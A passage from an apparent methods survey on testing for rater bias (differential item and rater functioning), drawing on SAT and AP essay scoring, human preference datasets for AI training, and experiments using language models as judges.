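Developers run the same risk when they keep the annotators who agree best with the panel. The outcome is less certain than Shapiro and colleagues suggest, because a bias also adds variation that lowers agreement with everyone else. If the bias is small and unrelated to quality, biased annotators agree with the panel average better than unbiased ones do when their share of the panel exceeds half the reliability of a single verdict. With a reliability of 0.4, they would need to make up more than 20% of the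 panel.

The settlement's reporting requirements are easier to defend than its selection rule. ETS collected no data on race for the Illinois exam from 1975 until the settlement, so nobody could check the exam properly. Reports on the exam still break down scores by education and ethnicity, as Pearson VUE's *2017 Candidate Performance Report* (2018) does. Researchers can't run the same kind of check on preference datasets that omit rater identities or prompt types. ETS's method of matching on total scores is harder to copy, because preference datasets have so few judgments on each pair.

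### Freedle and the SAT

In 2003 Roy Freedle of ETS claimed in the *Harvard Educational Review* that the SAT, a college admissions test, was biased against Black students. Freedle found that among students with the same total score, easy verbal questions favoured white students and hard ones favoured Black students. According to Inside Higher Ed, Freedle theorised that easy questions use expressions common in the dominant white culture, while students are more likely to learn difficult words through study. Freedle proposed a second score for Black students, calculated from the harder half of the verbal questions.

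Neil Dorans of ETS found that Freedle had wrongly left out students who gave no answer, dividing the number of correct answers by the number of students who attempted the question. *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias* (Dorans, 2010) shows the effect with two equally able groups. In each group, 40% answer a late question correctly, but half of one group never attempt it. Among those who do attempt it, that group's success rate is 80%, twice the other group's.

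*Differential Item Functioning for Minority Examinees on the SAT* (Schmitt and Dorans, 1988) found that Black and Hispanic students completed the SAT's verbal sections at different rates from white students with comparable scores. When Dorans counted the missing answers, the apparent benefit of Freedle's second score shrank substantially. The harder half of the test was also less reliable for Black students (0.83) than the easier half (0.89). The DIF analyses in *Examining Freedle's Claims About Bias and His Proposed Solution* (Dorans and Zeller, 2004) were inconsistent with Freedle's.

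Santelices and Wilson (2010), in *Unfair Treatment*, repeated the analysis on newer data from California. Their samples included about 3,300 white and 700 Black students for a 1994 edition of the SAT, and 6,600 and 900 for a 1999 edition. They again found DIF in opposite directions on easy and hard verbal questions, and concluded that Freedle had been right. They found no such effect in mathematics or for Latino students.

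Their main measure was the correlation between the share of all students who answered a question correctly and the question's DIF. A negative correlation means that harder questions are relatively favourable to Black students. Dorans pointed out that two of their samples had answered the same questions from a 1999 edition, with the sections in a different order, yet the correlations were −0.41 and −0.14. Dorans then analysed the national data for that edition, which covered 227,931 white and 28,753 Black students, and emphasised a correlation of −0.18.

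That figure is based on a measure of difficulty that uses only the success rate of Black students, so it is not directly comparable. DIF in their favour raises that rate, which in these data brings the correlation closer to zero. With Santelices and Wilson's measure of difficulty, the national data give −0.29, about midway between their two results. The pattern Freedle described therefore does appear in the 1999 edition. For the 1994 edition, Dorans reports a correlation of −0.02, again using the success rate of Black students.

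Even in the 1999 edition, the effect was small. The standard deviation of DIF across the 78 questions was about 3 percentage points. With a correlation of −0.29, a question that 39% of students answer correctly would favour Black students by just under one percentage point on average, and one that 81% answer correctly would favour white students by the same amount.

ETS's categories led to a similar conclusion. Of 468 verbal questions used in 1999, 452 were in category A, 15 in B and one in C, which favoured Black students. ETS had already screened the questions before using them, so these figures are weak evidence of how much DIF new questions have. Because of the circularity problem, none of these analyses could show whether the total score itself was fair.

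Analysts can easily repeat the mistake with missing answers in preference data. Suppose one annotator judges 100 medical pairs and chooses the better response in 70 of them. Another skips the 40 hardest pairs and chooses correctly in 48 of the other 60, a success rate of 80%. If the second annotator had guessed on the skipped pairs, the expected total would have been 68 correct choices. Unlike an unanswered SAT question, which earns no credit, a skipped pair is not necessarily an error, so the analyst should report the skipping rate separately for each prompt type.

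An analyst might also look for Freedle's pattern among raters, for example by testing whether strict raters are relatively lenient on medical prompts. This test needs a large panel of raters, because a correlation across five raters is significant at the 5% level only if it is beyond ±0.88, compared with about ±0.22 across 78 questions.

### Explaining flagged questions

Reviewers often fail to find out why a question has DIF. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) describes the results of such reviews as often confusing or inconclusive. Shapiro and colleagues argued that reviewers cannot see the bias in many, perhaps most, biased questions, although this claim also supported their case for an automatic rule.

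Reviewers also struggle to predict DIF. Maeda and Lu studied 42,180 English and mathematics questions for American schoolchildren. The question writers had followed guidelines for avoiding bias, but 6% of the questions still had a delta of at least 1.0 in either direction between girls and boys. Some of these results would be due to chance.

One explanation is that questions measure more than one skill. Roussos and Stout, whose work Camilli summarised, attribute DIF to secondary skills on which the groups differ. Suppose a question requires a main skill θ and a secondary skill η:

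logit P(correct) = a₁θ + a₂η − b

Among examinees with the same θ, the gap between the groups in logits is roughly

a₂ × [average η in the reference group − average η in the focal group]

This kind of DIF does not occur if the question does not require the secondary skill (a₂ = 0), or if equally able members of the two groups have the same average level of that skill.

Whether such DIF is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. Burton and Burton give the example of science tests that require some mathematics. The mathematics can be harder for women, who take fewer advanced courses on average. Because mathematics is an explicit part of what these tests should measure, developers keep such questions when necessary, but avoid them where they can.

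Maeda and Lu also found signs that DIF can reflect a skill the test is supposed to measure. They trained a language model to predict each question's DIF from its wording, then identified the words that most influenced the predictions. Words that predicted an advantage for girls, such as "summarize", tended to appear in writing tasks, and girls may write better than boys with the same total score. Other influential words, such as "a" and "two", had no obvious interpretation. Names such as John and Karen tended to predict an advantage for white students.

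The predictions had limited accuracy. The wording explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, 11% between Black and white students, and 4% between Native American and white students. Much of the rest was noise. Judging by the average standard errors, sampling error accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the gender figures and three-fifths in the Black-white figures. Maeda and Lu warn that the words are only correlated with DIF. If girls do better on questions about stories, deleting the phrase "read the following story" will not remove the difference.

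The idea of secondary skills applies well to raters. Suppose a rater appears 0.6 logits too lenient on medical prompts, and an analyst suspects the rater rewards warmth. The analyst can ask other people to score the warmth of each response and add these scores to the logistic regression. If the difference between prompt types falls to 0.1 logits, warmth explains most of it.

The developer then has to decide whether warmth should count. This is harder than in testing, where a blueprint lists the skills a test should cover. In many preference tasks, raters are asked only which response is better. Without written criteria, reviewers may find the cause of DRF and still disagree about whether it is a fault.

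Predicting DIF from wording is more useful for comparing groups of annotators than for comparing prompt types. When annotator groups are compared, each prompt takes the place of a test question, so a model could learn which wording divides the groups. The rater takes that place when prompt types are compared, and human raters have no wording to analyse.

### Gender and severity in essay scoring

*Differential Rater Functioning* reports that 18 raters in the 1999 Advanced Placement (AP) English literature exam were flagged for possible gender-related DRF. One of them, Rater 108, had normal fit statistics despite scoring boys' and girls' essays differently. The paper does not give the total number of raters, so that count is hard to interpret. A threshold of |z| ≥ 2 flags about one unbiased rater in 22 by chance, so 18 flags would be unremarkable among 400 raters but strong evidence of a problem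 among 50.

In *Monitoring Faculty Consultant Performance in the Advanced Placement English Literature and Composition*, Engelhard and Myford (2003) report that correcting for raters' general severity would have changed the grades of about 30% of students, almost always by one grade or less. The correction would not have affected some groups of students more than others. This does not rule out gender bias, because correcting a rater's general severity does not remove any difference in how severely that rater scores boys and girls.

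These differences matter most when different people rate different candidates. Raymond and Houston (1990), in *Detecting and Correcting for Rater Effects in Performance Assessment*, give two formulas for the reliability of an average of n ratings. V(c) is the variance between candidates, V(r) the variance in severity between raters, and V(e) the remaining error variance:

same raters for every candidate: V(c) / [V(c) + V(e)/n]

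different raters: V(c) / {V(c) + [V(r) + V(e)]/n}

If V(c) and V(e) are 1, V(r) is 0.5 and each candidate has two ratings, reliability is 0.67 when the same raters score every candidate and 0.57 when different raters score different candidates. Raymond and Houston put the reliability of ratings in practice at about 0.30 to 0.75. They deleted two-thirds of the ratings from a small, complete simulated data set and tried four statistical corrections for rater severity. All four estimated the candidates' performance more accurately than adding up the remaining ratings.

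Developers who score single responses can expect the same problem with rater severity, probably in a worse form, because many annotators have less training and looser instructions than essay raters. The problem doesn't arise when annotators only choose between two responses to the same prompt, because an annotator's severity applies equally to both responses and cancels out.

Statistics alone rarely explain why a rater differs from the others. In *Monitoring and Improving a Portfolio Assessment System*, Myford and Mislevy (1995) combined statistical analysis of AP art portfolio scores with qualitative study of the evidence and standards behind them, and argued that both are necessary. Some preference datasets make the qualitative part fairly easy. For example, an analyst who finds DRF on medical prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference could read the annotator's written reasons for their preferences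 on those prompts.

### Raters who change over time

A rater's standards may also change during a scoring session. In *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007) looked for changes in raters' severity, accuracy and use of particular scores. They also examined whether linking raters through a common set of benchmark essays would make such changes easier to detect.

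In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford reports that some essay raters for the 2002 AP English literature exam changed significantly in accuracy as scoring progressed, while others changed how they used the score categories. This makes it more plausible that preference annotators change during a long job, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggested, but it does not show that stress is the cause.

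Drift can look like DRF if annotators see different prompt types at different times. Suppose a rater becomes 0.5 logits harsher halfway through a job. If the rater judges 80% of the medical responses but 20% of the coding responses in the second half, the rater will appear about 0.3 logits harsher on medical prompts. Mixing the prompt types throughout the job prevents this. If the data already exist, the analyst can add the date or position of each judgment to the logistic regression, as long as the rater judged both prompt types in each period.

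Benchmark responses are also practical for preference data. If all raters judge a shared set of responses, as suggested earlier, a developer could spread these over the whole job and check whether the verdicts change. Human raters may remember the responses, so several sets of similar quality would be better. A language model with fixed weights and instructions does not get tired, but a new version may have different biases and needs a new check.

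### Routine checks at Duolingo

The Duolingo English Test, which many universities accept as proof of proficiency, uses automated systems to score writing and speaking. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues, 2024) explains how Duolingo checks these systems for DRF. Analysts compare scores by gender and first language after controlling for the quality of the response. They examine both the final scores and the features used to compute them, including measures of vocabulary and grammatical errors.

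Checking each feature separately can reveal biases that cancel out in the final score. For example, a scoring system might give speakers of one language too little credit for grammar and too much for vocabulary. A developer could run the same check on a model rater that scores accuracy, clarity and warmth before giving an overall verdict. On medical prompts, the rater might give too much credit for warmth and too little for accuracy, and these errors could cancel out in the verdict.

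For the writing task, the data used to train and check the system include roughly equal numbers of men and women from seven language backgrounds. A developer auditing raters could likewise collect an equal number of judgments on each prompt type, even if users ask about some subjects much more often than others.

Duolingo also tests its questions for DIF and returns flagged ones to human reviewers. A separate system produces weekly reports on score quality and changes in the population of test takers, because a fair scoring system may become unfair as that population changes. Similarly, a model rater may need a new audit when users start asking different kinds of medical questions.

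The chapter, most of whose authors worked at Duolingo, does not report how many questions or scoring systems the checks flagged. It shows that routine checks are feasible, but not how much bias they find or remove. Duolingo's trained human raters also score essays from 1 to 6 with a detailed rubric, and the company monitors their agreement. This gives it a better measure of quality than most preference datasets have, although these raters may share biases too.

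## Evidence from human ratings

No published study appears to have run a DIF or DRF test by prompt type on human preferences between AI responses, although a limited search may have missed one. Sachdeva and Boudol tested similar interactions, but in language models' ratings of hate speech. The closest analyses of human ratings estimate each rater's severity, check whether raters repeat their own judgments, or measure how much they favour long responses.

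### Severity in ratings of summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed part of the human ratings that OpenAI published from its early work on training models to summarise text. In that part, 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles on four criteria, from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences.

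At least two raters scored 371 of the summaries. Their agreement was poor to moderate:

| Criterion | Weighted kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.58 |
| Coverage of the article | 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.56 |
| Overall quality | 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.56 |
| Coherence | 0.31 | 0.21 to 0.40 |

Two raters gave exactly the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but kappa is only 0.50 because raters gave so many summaries a 7 that they would often have agreed by chance. The much higher kappa for HelpSteer3-Preference (0.890) was calculated after its makers had removed outlying annotations, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe no such filtering.

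They fitted a separate many-facet Rasch model to the ratings of each source, so a rater could have up to 19 estimates of severity. Three raters were lenient on nearly every source and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale for many sources. But a single rater's estimates also varied noticeably from source to source, which is how DRF would appear if source replaced prompt type.

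The paper does not test whether this variation is larger than chance would produce, and each estimate is based on little data. The dataset has 6,312 records, each with one rater's four scores for one summary, which is about 22 summaries for each combination of the 19 sources and 15 raters. Only 371 summaries were scored by more than one rater. That is about 20 per source, and it takes at least 14 to connect 15 raters. Raters also scored different summaries of the same article, but a model fitted to one source cannot use that link. A rater who happened to receive several poor summaries from one source could therefore look harsh on that source.

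### The changed rankings

Adjusting for raters changed which models ranked highest. By average score, T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human-written summaries, ranked first. A smaller model trained the same way came second, and a model trained on human feedback came third. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above every other model and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

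Differences in general severity can explain this only if different raters scored different sources. According to the paper, most raters judged all 19 summaries of each article they saw. If so, a harsh rater would lower every source's average by about the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. Coverage was probably less complete, since 6,312 records for 639 articles is about ten per article, but the paper doesn't report how unevenly raters were spread across sources.

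Another problem is that each of the separate models has its own zero point. If every model sets the average severity of its raters to zero, the ranking assumes that the panel was equally severe on all 19 sources. If every model instead sets the average quality of its summaries to zero, the sources cannot be compared. The paper describes no step that puts the 19 models on a common scale, so the new ranking is tentative. The paper's authors call the results a proof of concept.

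A single model for all the data would have solved this. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried one with an added term for the source, but they could not estimate it because of what they call identification issues. This is probably because each summary comes from only one source, which creates the same ambiguity as responses that belong to only one prompt type. One remedy is to make the summaries' quality terms average zero within each source, so that the source term represents the source's average quality. An analyst could then add a term for each combination of rater and source, and test whether a rater's severity relative to the panel changes across sources. This would be a proper DRF test by source, but it could not test for differences between prompt types, because every prompt asked for a summary of a news article.

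Treating raters as test items predates these data. *Identifying Annotator Bias* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2020) applied the graded response model, an item response model for ordered scores, to raters of computer-generated questions. For each boundary on the scale, the model estimates the quality at which a rater is equally likely to score above or below it. In the paper's illustration, one rater has an even chance of giving at least a 3 at a quality of 0.1, and another at 0.6. The two will disagree most about sentences between those values, where the second rater tends to give lower scores.

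In the real ratings examined, Judge 3 gave slightly higher scores than Judge 1 for ambiguity, fluency and relevance, but lower scores for variety. An agreement rate would not reveal this reversal. With only two judges, though, nobody can tell which of them had the unusual standard for variety. The analysis also compares criteria rather than kinds of prompt.

### Do annotators repeat their own judgments?

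A rater's verdicts are easier to interpret if the rater would give them again. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who scored similar items differently in two datasets. In PRISM, people score AI responses from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if one annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points:

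| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 14 (100%) |
| Annotators with at least one | 103 (26.6%) | 91 (91%) |
| Average difference in those pairs | 34 points | 42 points |

These rates overstate the problem. Of the 136 pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other pairs, the annotator may have scored the two responses differently because one was better. Ghafouri and colleagues based their closer analysis on the 44 pairs in which the prompt, response and model were all the same.

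In one of the 44 cases, an annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the cases to non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no real opinion. They attributed 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to errors such as not reading the response, and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

Coders classified all 18 cases that involved greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 cases on subjective, value-laden or creative and other set tasks. Annotators may be unreliable in different ways on different kinds of prompt, but the pattern is partly built in because the coders used the type of content to decide what counted as a non-attitude. The coders also examined only inconsistent pairs, so we can't say that greetings cause more inconsistency than other prompts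 without knowing how many greetings annotators scored consistently.

The 91% figure for PluriHarms has a similar weakness. Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of them one prompt was worse than the other. For example, one prompt asked how to gain the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asked about 14- to 16-year-olds. An annotator who gave these different scores may have been consistent.

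The three pairs with the same meaning are better evidence. Across 281 comparisons, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. The results varied by subject:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average scores | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
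| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The Goldman Sachs questions are harmless, so nearly everyone scored them close to 0 and large differences were hardly possible. For the reactor prompts, however, the average score fell by 15 points when the wording changed. Random carelessness would not move the average much, so either the annotators as a group reacted to the wording, or they saw a difference in danger between prompts that a single researcher had judged equivalent.

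### Changed harm labels after filtering

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent annotators affect the final labels. For each annotator, they compared how much the person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of prompts. They called the ratio of the two the inconsistency ratio.

The name is questionable because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. A careful annotator who gives 5 to a question about privacy settings and 95 to a request for help with stalking will have a high ratio on privacy. In a statistical model of these ratios, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance and differences between annotators for about a tenth. The differences between themes could mean people are less consistent on some subjects, or just that some themes contain a wider range of prompts. If particular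 annotators were inconsistent on particular themes, that would appear in the remaining variance, mixed with noise.

To simulate a small panel, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority verdict, counting a score above 50 as harmful. According to the main text, filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix instead reports that 17 labels changed when only the more consistent half of the annotators remained, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half remained. Together, these 28 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the figure in the main text may combine two opposite filters. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of the labels.

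The changes do not show that filtering made the labels more accurate. The more consistent annotators gave scores 13 points higher on average, so keeping only them makes the panel stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues also do not report how many labels would change if they kept a random half. A developer who filters annotators by consistency should check whether the filter has also changed the panel's severity, and on which prompt types.

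Annotators can also contradict themselves when the format changes. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 graduate students to judge responses from an Anthropic dataset in two ways. The students scored each response alone from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two responses to the same prompt or declared no preference. The verdict implied by an annotator's scores matched that annotator's choice only 60% of the time. Two annotators who both made choices agreed 59% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie, and counting those as agreement raises the figures to 88% and 81%.

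This complicates the plan of collecting some single ratings to measure severity and some choices to train the reward model. Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that the two formats may lead people to weigh different qualities. If so, a rater's severity in single ratings may not reliably predict the standards that rater applies when choosing between responses.

### Consistent annotators who read "helpful" differently

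Ghafouri and colleagues propose measuring the share of repeated items on which an annotator gives the same answer. Repeating items does not expose an annotator who applies the same unusual standard every time. An annotator who always rewards information and another who always rewards comfort could both score 100%.

Ghafouri and colleagues therefore conclude that consistency checks need to be combined with other methods, including DIF analysis. They do not run a DIF analysis themselves, and they recommend one only at the most thorough of three levels of checking, which adds at least 50% to the cost of annotation. At that level, a developer would recruit annotators from distinct demographic or cultural groups, test whether items work differently between the groups, and interview 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the criteria.

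That analysis would miss the difference between the two annotators in the example if they belonged to the same group. A DRF test by prompt type might detect it. The two would mostly agree on coding prompts, where few responses offer comfort. On medical prompts, the annotator who rewards comfort would favour gentler responses, and this shift would be visible in comparison with the other raters. The test could not determine which reading of "helpful" is right, but it would show the developer where the instructions need to be clearer.

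### Length and formatting in MultiPref

The strongest evidence of a specific bias in real preference data comes from MultiPref, which Ferrara and colleagues used to test their adjusted training method. They found that when one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators chose the longer one 73% of the time (0.99 logits). Annotators chose responses with markdown over those without it almost as often (0.98 logits).

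These raw rates are not matched on quality, so they may include impact, because a longer answer is sometimes better. When Ferrara and colleagues estimated the preference for length while training a language model on the same choices, the average weight was lower, at about 0.8 logits with a small model and 0.7 with a larger one. With a weight of 0.8, an annotator would choose the longer of two equally good responses 69% of the time. The choices alone cannot determine the average weight, so the estimate depends partly on how the training proceeds. When the researchers started the estimate at 0.99 instead of 0, it settled slightly higher, at 0.84.

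Ordinary training on these choices made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer on average (a token is a word or part of one). The adjusted method removed about half of this increase. To test whether the model had also learned the bias, Ferrara and colleagues had it predict choices left out of training. The ordinary model was 13 percentage points more accurate on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs, which suggests it had learned to expect a preference for length. With the adjustment, the difference fell to 2 points or less.

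A simple length penalty did worse on this check. It shortened the answers more, but the trained model then tended to prefer the shorter response and predicted the annotators' choices less well when the lengths differed. Correcting for length also did not remove the preference for formatting.

The formatting results show why testing the ratings directly is useful. Annotators favoured markdown about as strongly as they favoured length, yet ordinary training raised the share of answers with markdown only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs. A developer who looked only at the model's output could easily have missed the bias. The prediction check revealed it as a 7-point difference, which the adjustment reduced to almost nothing.

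It is less clear whether the method can identify which annotators are biased. In the experiment with simulated annotators, the estimated weights correlated with the true ones at 0.95 for gender-coded names and 0.98 for race-coded names. However, each simulated annotator made about 430 judgments, and their choices followed the same formula that the method assumes. The true weights of MultiPref's annotators are unknown. One version of the method, which gave each of them an independent weight, removed only 17% of the added length, and 16% after the researchers shuffled the annotators' identities. The successful versions relied on the average weight, so the reduction in length is evidence of a bias across the panel but provides little information about individual annotators.

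The method also gives each annotator one weight for length across all prompts, so it would average a preference that occurs only on medical prompts with the annotator's behaviour on all other prompts.

### A proposal about stress

The rater's condition might also change during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions and a plan for a pilot study to test their hypothesis about stress, but they have no results from raters.

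They argue that if stress pushes judgments in one direction, more data will not remove its effect. Suppose rested annotators choose the warmer of two responses 50% of the time and stressed annotators choose it 70% of the time. If annotators are stressed during 30% of their judgments, the warmer response wins 56% of the time overall, a shift of 0.24 logits. Collecting ten times as many judgments under the same conditions would make the 56% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 50%. Annotators who work under the same conditions may also shift together, so agreement between them would not reveal the problem.

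The hypothesis is plausible but has little direct support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, and that much less is known about people who rank AI responses. They suggest that strain could carry over when the same workers rotate between the two tasks. Outsiders cannot check whether it does, because preference datasets rarely record what an annotator saw earlier, the length of the shift or the timing of breaks.

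The planned pilot would check the output of publicly available models for signs such as unusually intense emotional validation. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about raters, because a model could have picked up that style in other ways. A more direct test would compare the same annotators' judgments of responses of known quality before and after distressing work. Stress, like other changes over time, could look like DRF if distressing prompts were concentrated in one category, such as self-harm.

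### Which datasets could support a direct test

Testing for differential rater functioning (DRF) by prompt type requires data that record who made each judgment and which category each prompt belongs to. Several raters must also judge the same responses within each prompt type. Repeated items are not essential, but they show whether an apparent change in a rater's standard is larger than that rater's ordinary inconsistency.

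Few public datasets have all of these. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes two of the larger ones. MultiPref has four annotations for each pair, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. HelpSteer2's annotators score each response separately, so its data could in principle show raters' severity as well as their preferences. The table lists what the studies in this section report about each dataset, with a dash where they do not report a field.

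| Dataset | Rater identity | Overlap | Prompt types | Repeated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | 15 raters | 371 summaries with two or more raters | News summaries only | – |
| MultiPref | 227 annotators | 4 per pair | – | – |
| HelpSteer2 | – | 3 to 5 per pair | – | – |
| PRISM | Yes | – | Added by researchers for 44 cases | A few, by chance |
| PluriHarms | 100 annotators | At least 90 per similar pair | Harm themes, added by language models | None identical, 7 similar pairs |
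| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 33 annotators | 2 per item | Half "helpful", half "harmless" | Every item, in two formats |

Prompt type is the easiest field to add afterwards. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes by having three language models label them and keeping only the labels on which all three agreed. An analyst could label the MultiPref prompts the same way.

An analyst could then use MultiPref to test whether crowd workers, as a group, favour length more than experts do, and whether that difference is larger on medical prompts than on coding prompts. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair, so the analyst would not need to match the groups on response quality. The result would still be relative, since the experts may favour length too. Most individual annotators made too few judgments to be tested separately.

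PluriHarms is better suited to studying individuals. Because so many people rated the same prompts, the average of the other annotators' ratings is a very reliable matching score, and an analyst could use it to test whether one annotator is unusually harsh on a theme such as privacy. However, each theme has only a few prompts, so it would make sense to combine related themes. The annotators rated the harm in prompts, so the findings might not carry over to judgments of how good a response is.

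The data from Dsouza and Kovatchev come closest to having everything a differential item functioning analysis needs, but each annotator saw only about 40 prompts and 80 responses. If half of the responses were of each type, and we reduced the scores to accept or reject, an annotator's severity would have to differ by about 1.4 logits between the two types for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

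New datasets could include repeated items at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation job would add $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. A test by prompt type would need that many per annotator for each type. If an annotator judges 2,000 items and one in twenty is medical, repeating a random 5% gives only about five medical repeats, so the developer should select the repeated items by prompt type.

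Rater identity is the field that outsiders cannot restore once a publisher has removed it. Publishers have reason to be cautious, because an estimate of someone's bias towards gender-coded or race-coded names is sensitive. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating both the identifiers and the estimates as personal data. But all of these methods would work with a random code for each annotator instead of a real name.

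## Experiments with language models as raters

Few human datasets record everything a DRF test needs. An experimenter can cheaply produce the missing data by using language models as raters. Every model can score every response, repeat each judgment, and judge again after the experimenter changes one condition.

### Complete, repeated and controlled judgments

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli had 12 models from four providers score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, with no missing scores. The full audit, which also included 1,400 English essays and further checks, took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460. Analysts of human ratings usually need an item response model to distinguish harsh raters from poor essays. Here all the models scored the same essays, so simple averages ranked the models by severity in the same order as two separate Rasch analyses.

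Repeating a judgment shows how much a model's scores vary by chance, but it does not make them more accurate. A single score was reproducible enough to meet the audit's target for nine of the 12 models, and the other three needed two scores. Depending on the model, 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats came from the sampling temperature, a setting that adds randomness to a model's output.

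Changing a condition is more informative because the experimenter can present the same response twice and alter only an irrelevant cue. The quality of the response is then the same in both conditions and doesn't have to be estimated. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) studies seven biases this way, including one where the cue is the author's stated social identity.

We could use such an experiment to test for DRF by checking whether the cue's effect changes with the prompt type. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) comes close to this test. Irrelevant cues, such as the author's age or education, shifted models' verdicts by about 23% on average in a creative writing dataset and 18% in ELI5, a dataset of requests for simple explanations. The difference may not mean that the cues had more influence on creative writing, because a cue worth 1 logit raises a rate of 50% by 23 percentage points but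 a rate of 67% by only 18. Comparing the shifts in logits would be fairer.

The judging instructions can also create differences in leniency. In an experiment on answers to questions about videos, *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that a model became more lenient when most of the examples in its instructions were accepted answers, but not harsher when the same share were rejected answers. A developer who writes separate examples for medical and coding prompts should therefore include the same share of accepted answers in both.

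### Nine models on a hate speech scale

The fullest DRF study of model raters so far is the hate speech experiment by Sachdeva and Boudol. It uses a scale from *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020). Kennedy's team collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and asked 11,143 American crowd workers ten questions about them, ranging from whether a comment was negative to whether it called for mass killing. They then used a many-facet Rasch model to combine the answers into one score per comment.

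Sachdeva and Boudol asked nine models the same questions, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human ratings, then estimated each model's severity on that scale. A more severe rater is less likely to call a given comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human, with estimates from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama.

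They then tested whether severity changed with three conditions:

| Condition | Comments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The question (criterion) | 70 | 30 of 90 interaction terms significant |
| The order of the questions | 70 | 4 of 9 models significantly affected |
| The group that the comment targets | 5,990 | 82 of 126 interaction terms significant |

The paper marks significance starting at p < 0.1. If the counts use that threshold, chance alone would produce about 9 of the 30 significant terms and 13 of the 82.

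On the overall question of whether a comment was hate speech, all nine models were more likely to answer yes than their general severity predicted. They were mostly less likely to report dehumanization, violence or calls for genocide. One comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanizing, but only 22% of the models did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret the most serious questions more literally.

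The overall question also shows that agreement among models can be misleading. The models agreed with one another more on this question than on eight of the other nine (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86, against 0.66 for people), but they agreed with the median human less on it than on any other. A developer who compared the models only with each other would have considered it one of the most reliable questions.

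Reversing the question order made Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B less likely to call comments hateful. These four models had the lowest scores of the nine on a general capability index. The odds ratios ranged from 1.31 for MiniMax to 1.84 for GPT-OSS. If a model originally had a 50% chance of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers, the reversal would lower that chance to 43% with the smaller odds ratio and 35% with the larger.

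However, the printed prompts differ in more than question order. The reversed version omits an example that explained dehumanization, leaves the last two questions in place and keeps the original order in the answer template. The odds ratios therefore measure the effect of the whole rewritten prompt.

The results for target groups are the closest to a comparison of prompt types. All nine models called comments about Muslims hateful more readily than expected, and most did the same for comments about Jews. The models were generally less ready to call comments about gay people hateful. For comments about Black people, the more capable models tended to use the label less readily than expected, and the less capable ones more readily.

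Some of the 82 significant terms may be significant only because their standard errors are too small. The degrees of freedom suggest that the tests treated a model's ten answers about one comment as ten independent observations. In Sunkavalli's audit, a model's five scores for the same essay had an average correlation of 0.26 even after the analysis controlled for the essay's quality. If the ten answers had the same correlation, the variance would be about 3.3 times as large. The joint chi-square for all target groups would then fall from 2,723 to about 800, still far above the 5% threshold of about 163. We can therefore be confident that severity on this scale varies with the target group, but less confident about individual terms near the significance threshold.

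### What the human anchor implies

These results compare models with people, so an error in the human scores would look like an opposite bias in the models. Let c(t) be the amount by which the human scale overstates the hatefulness of comments about group t. If a model's real extra severity on those comments is d(j, t), the analysis estimates

d(j, t) + c(t)

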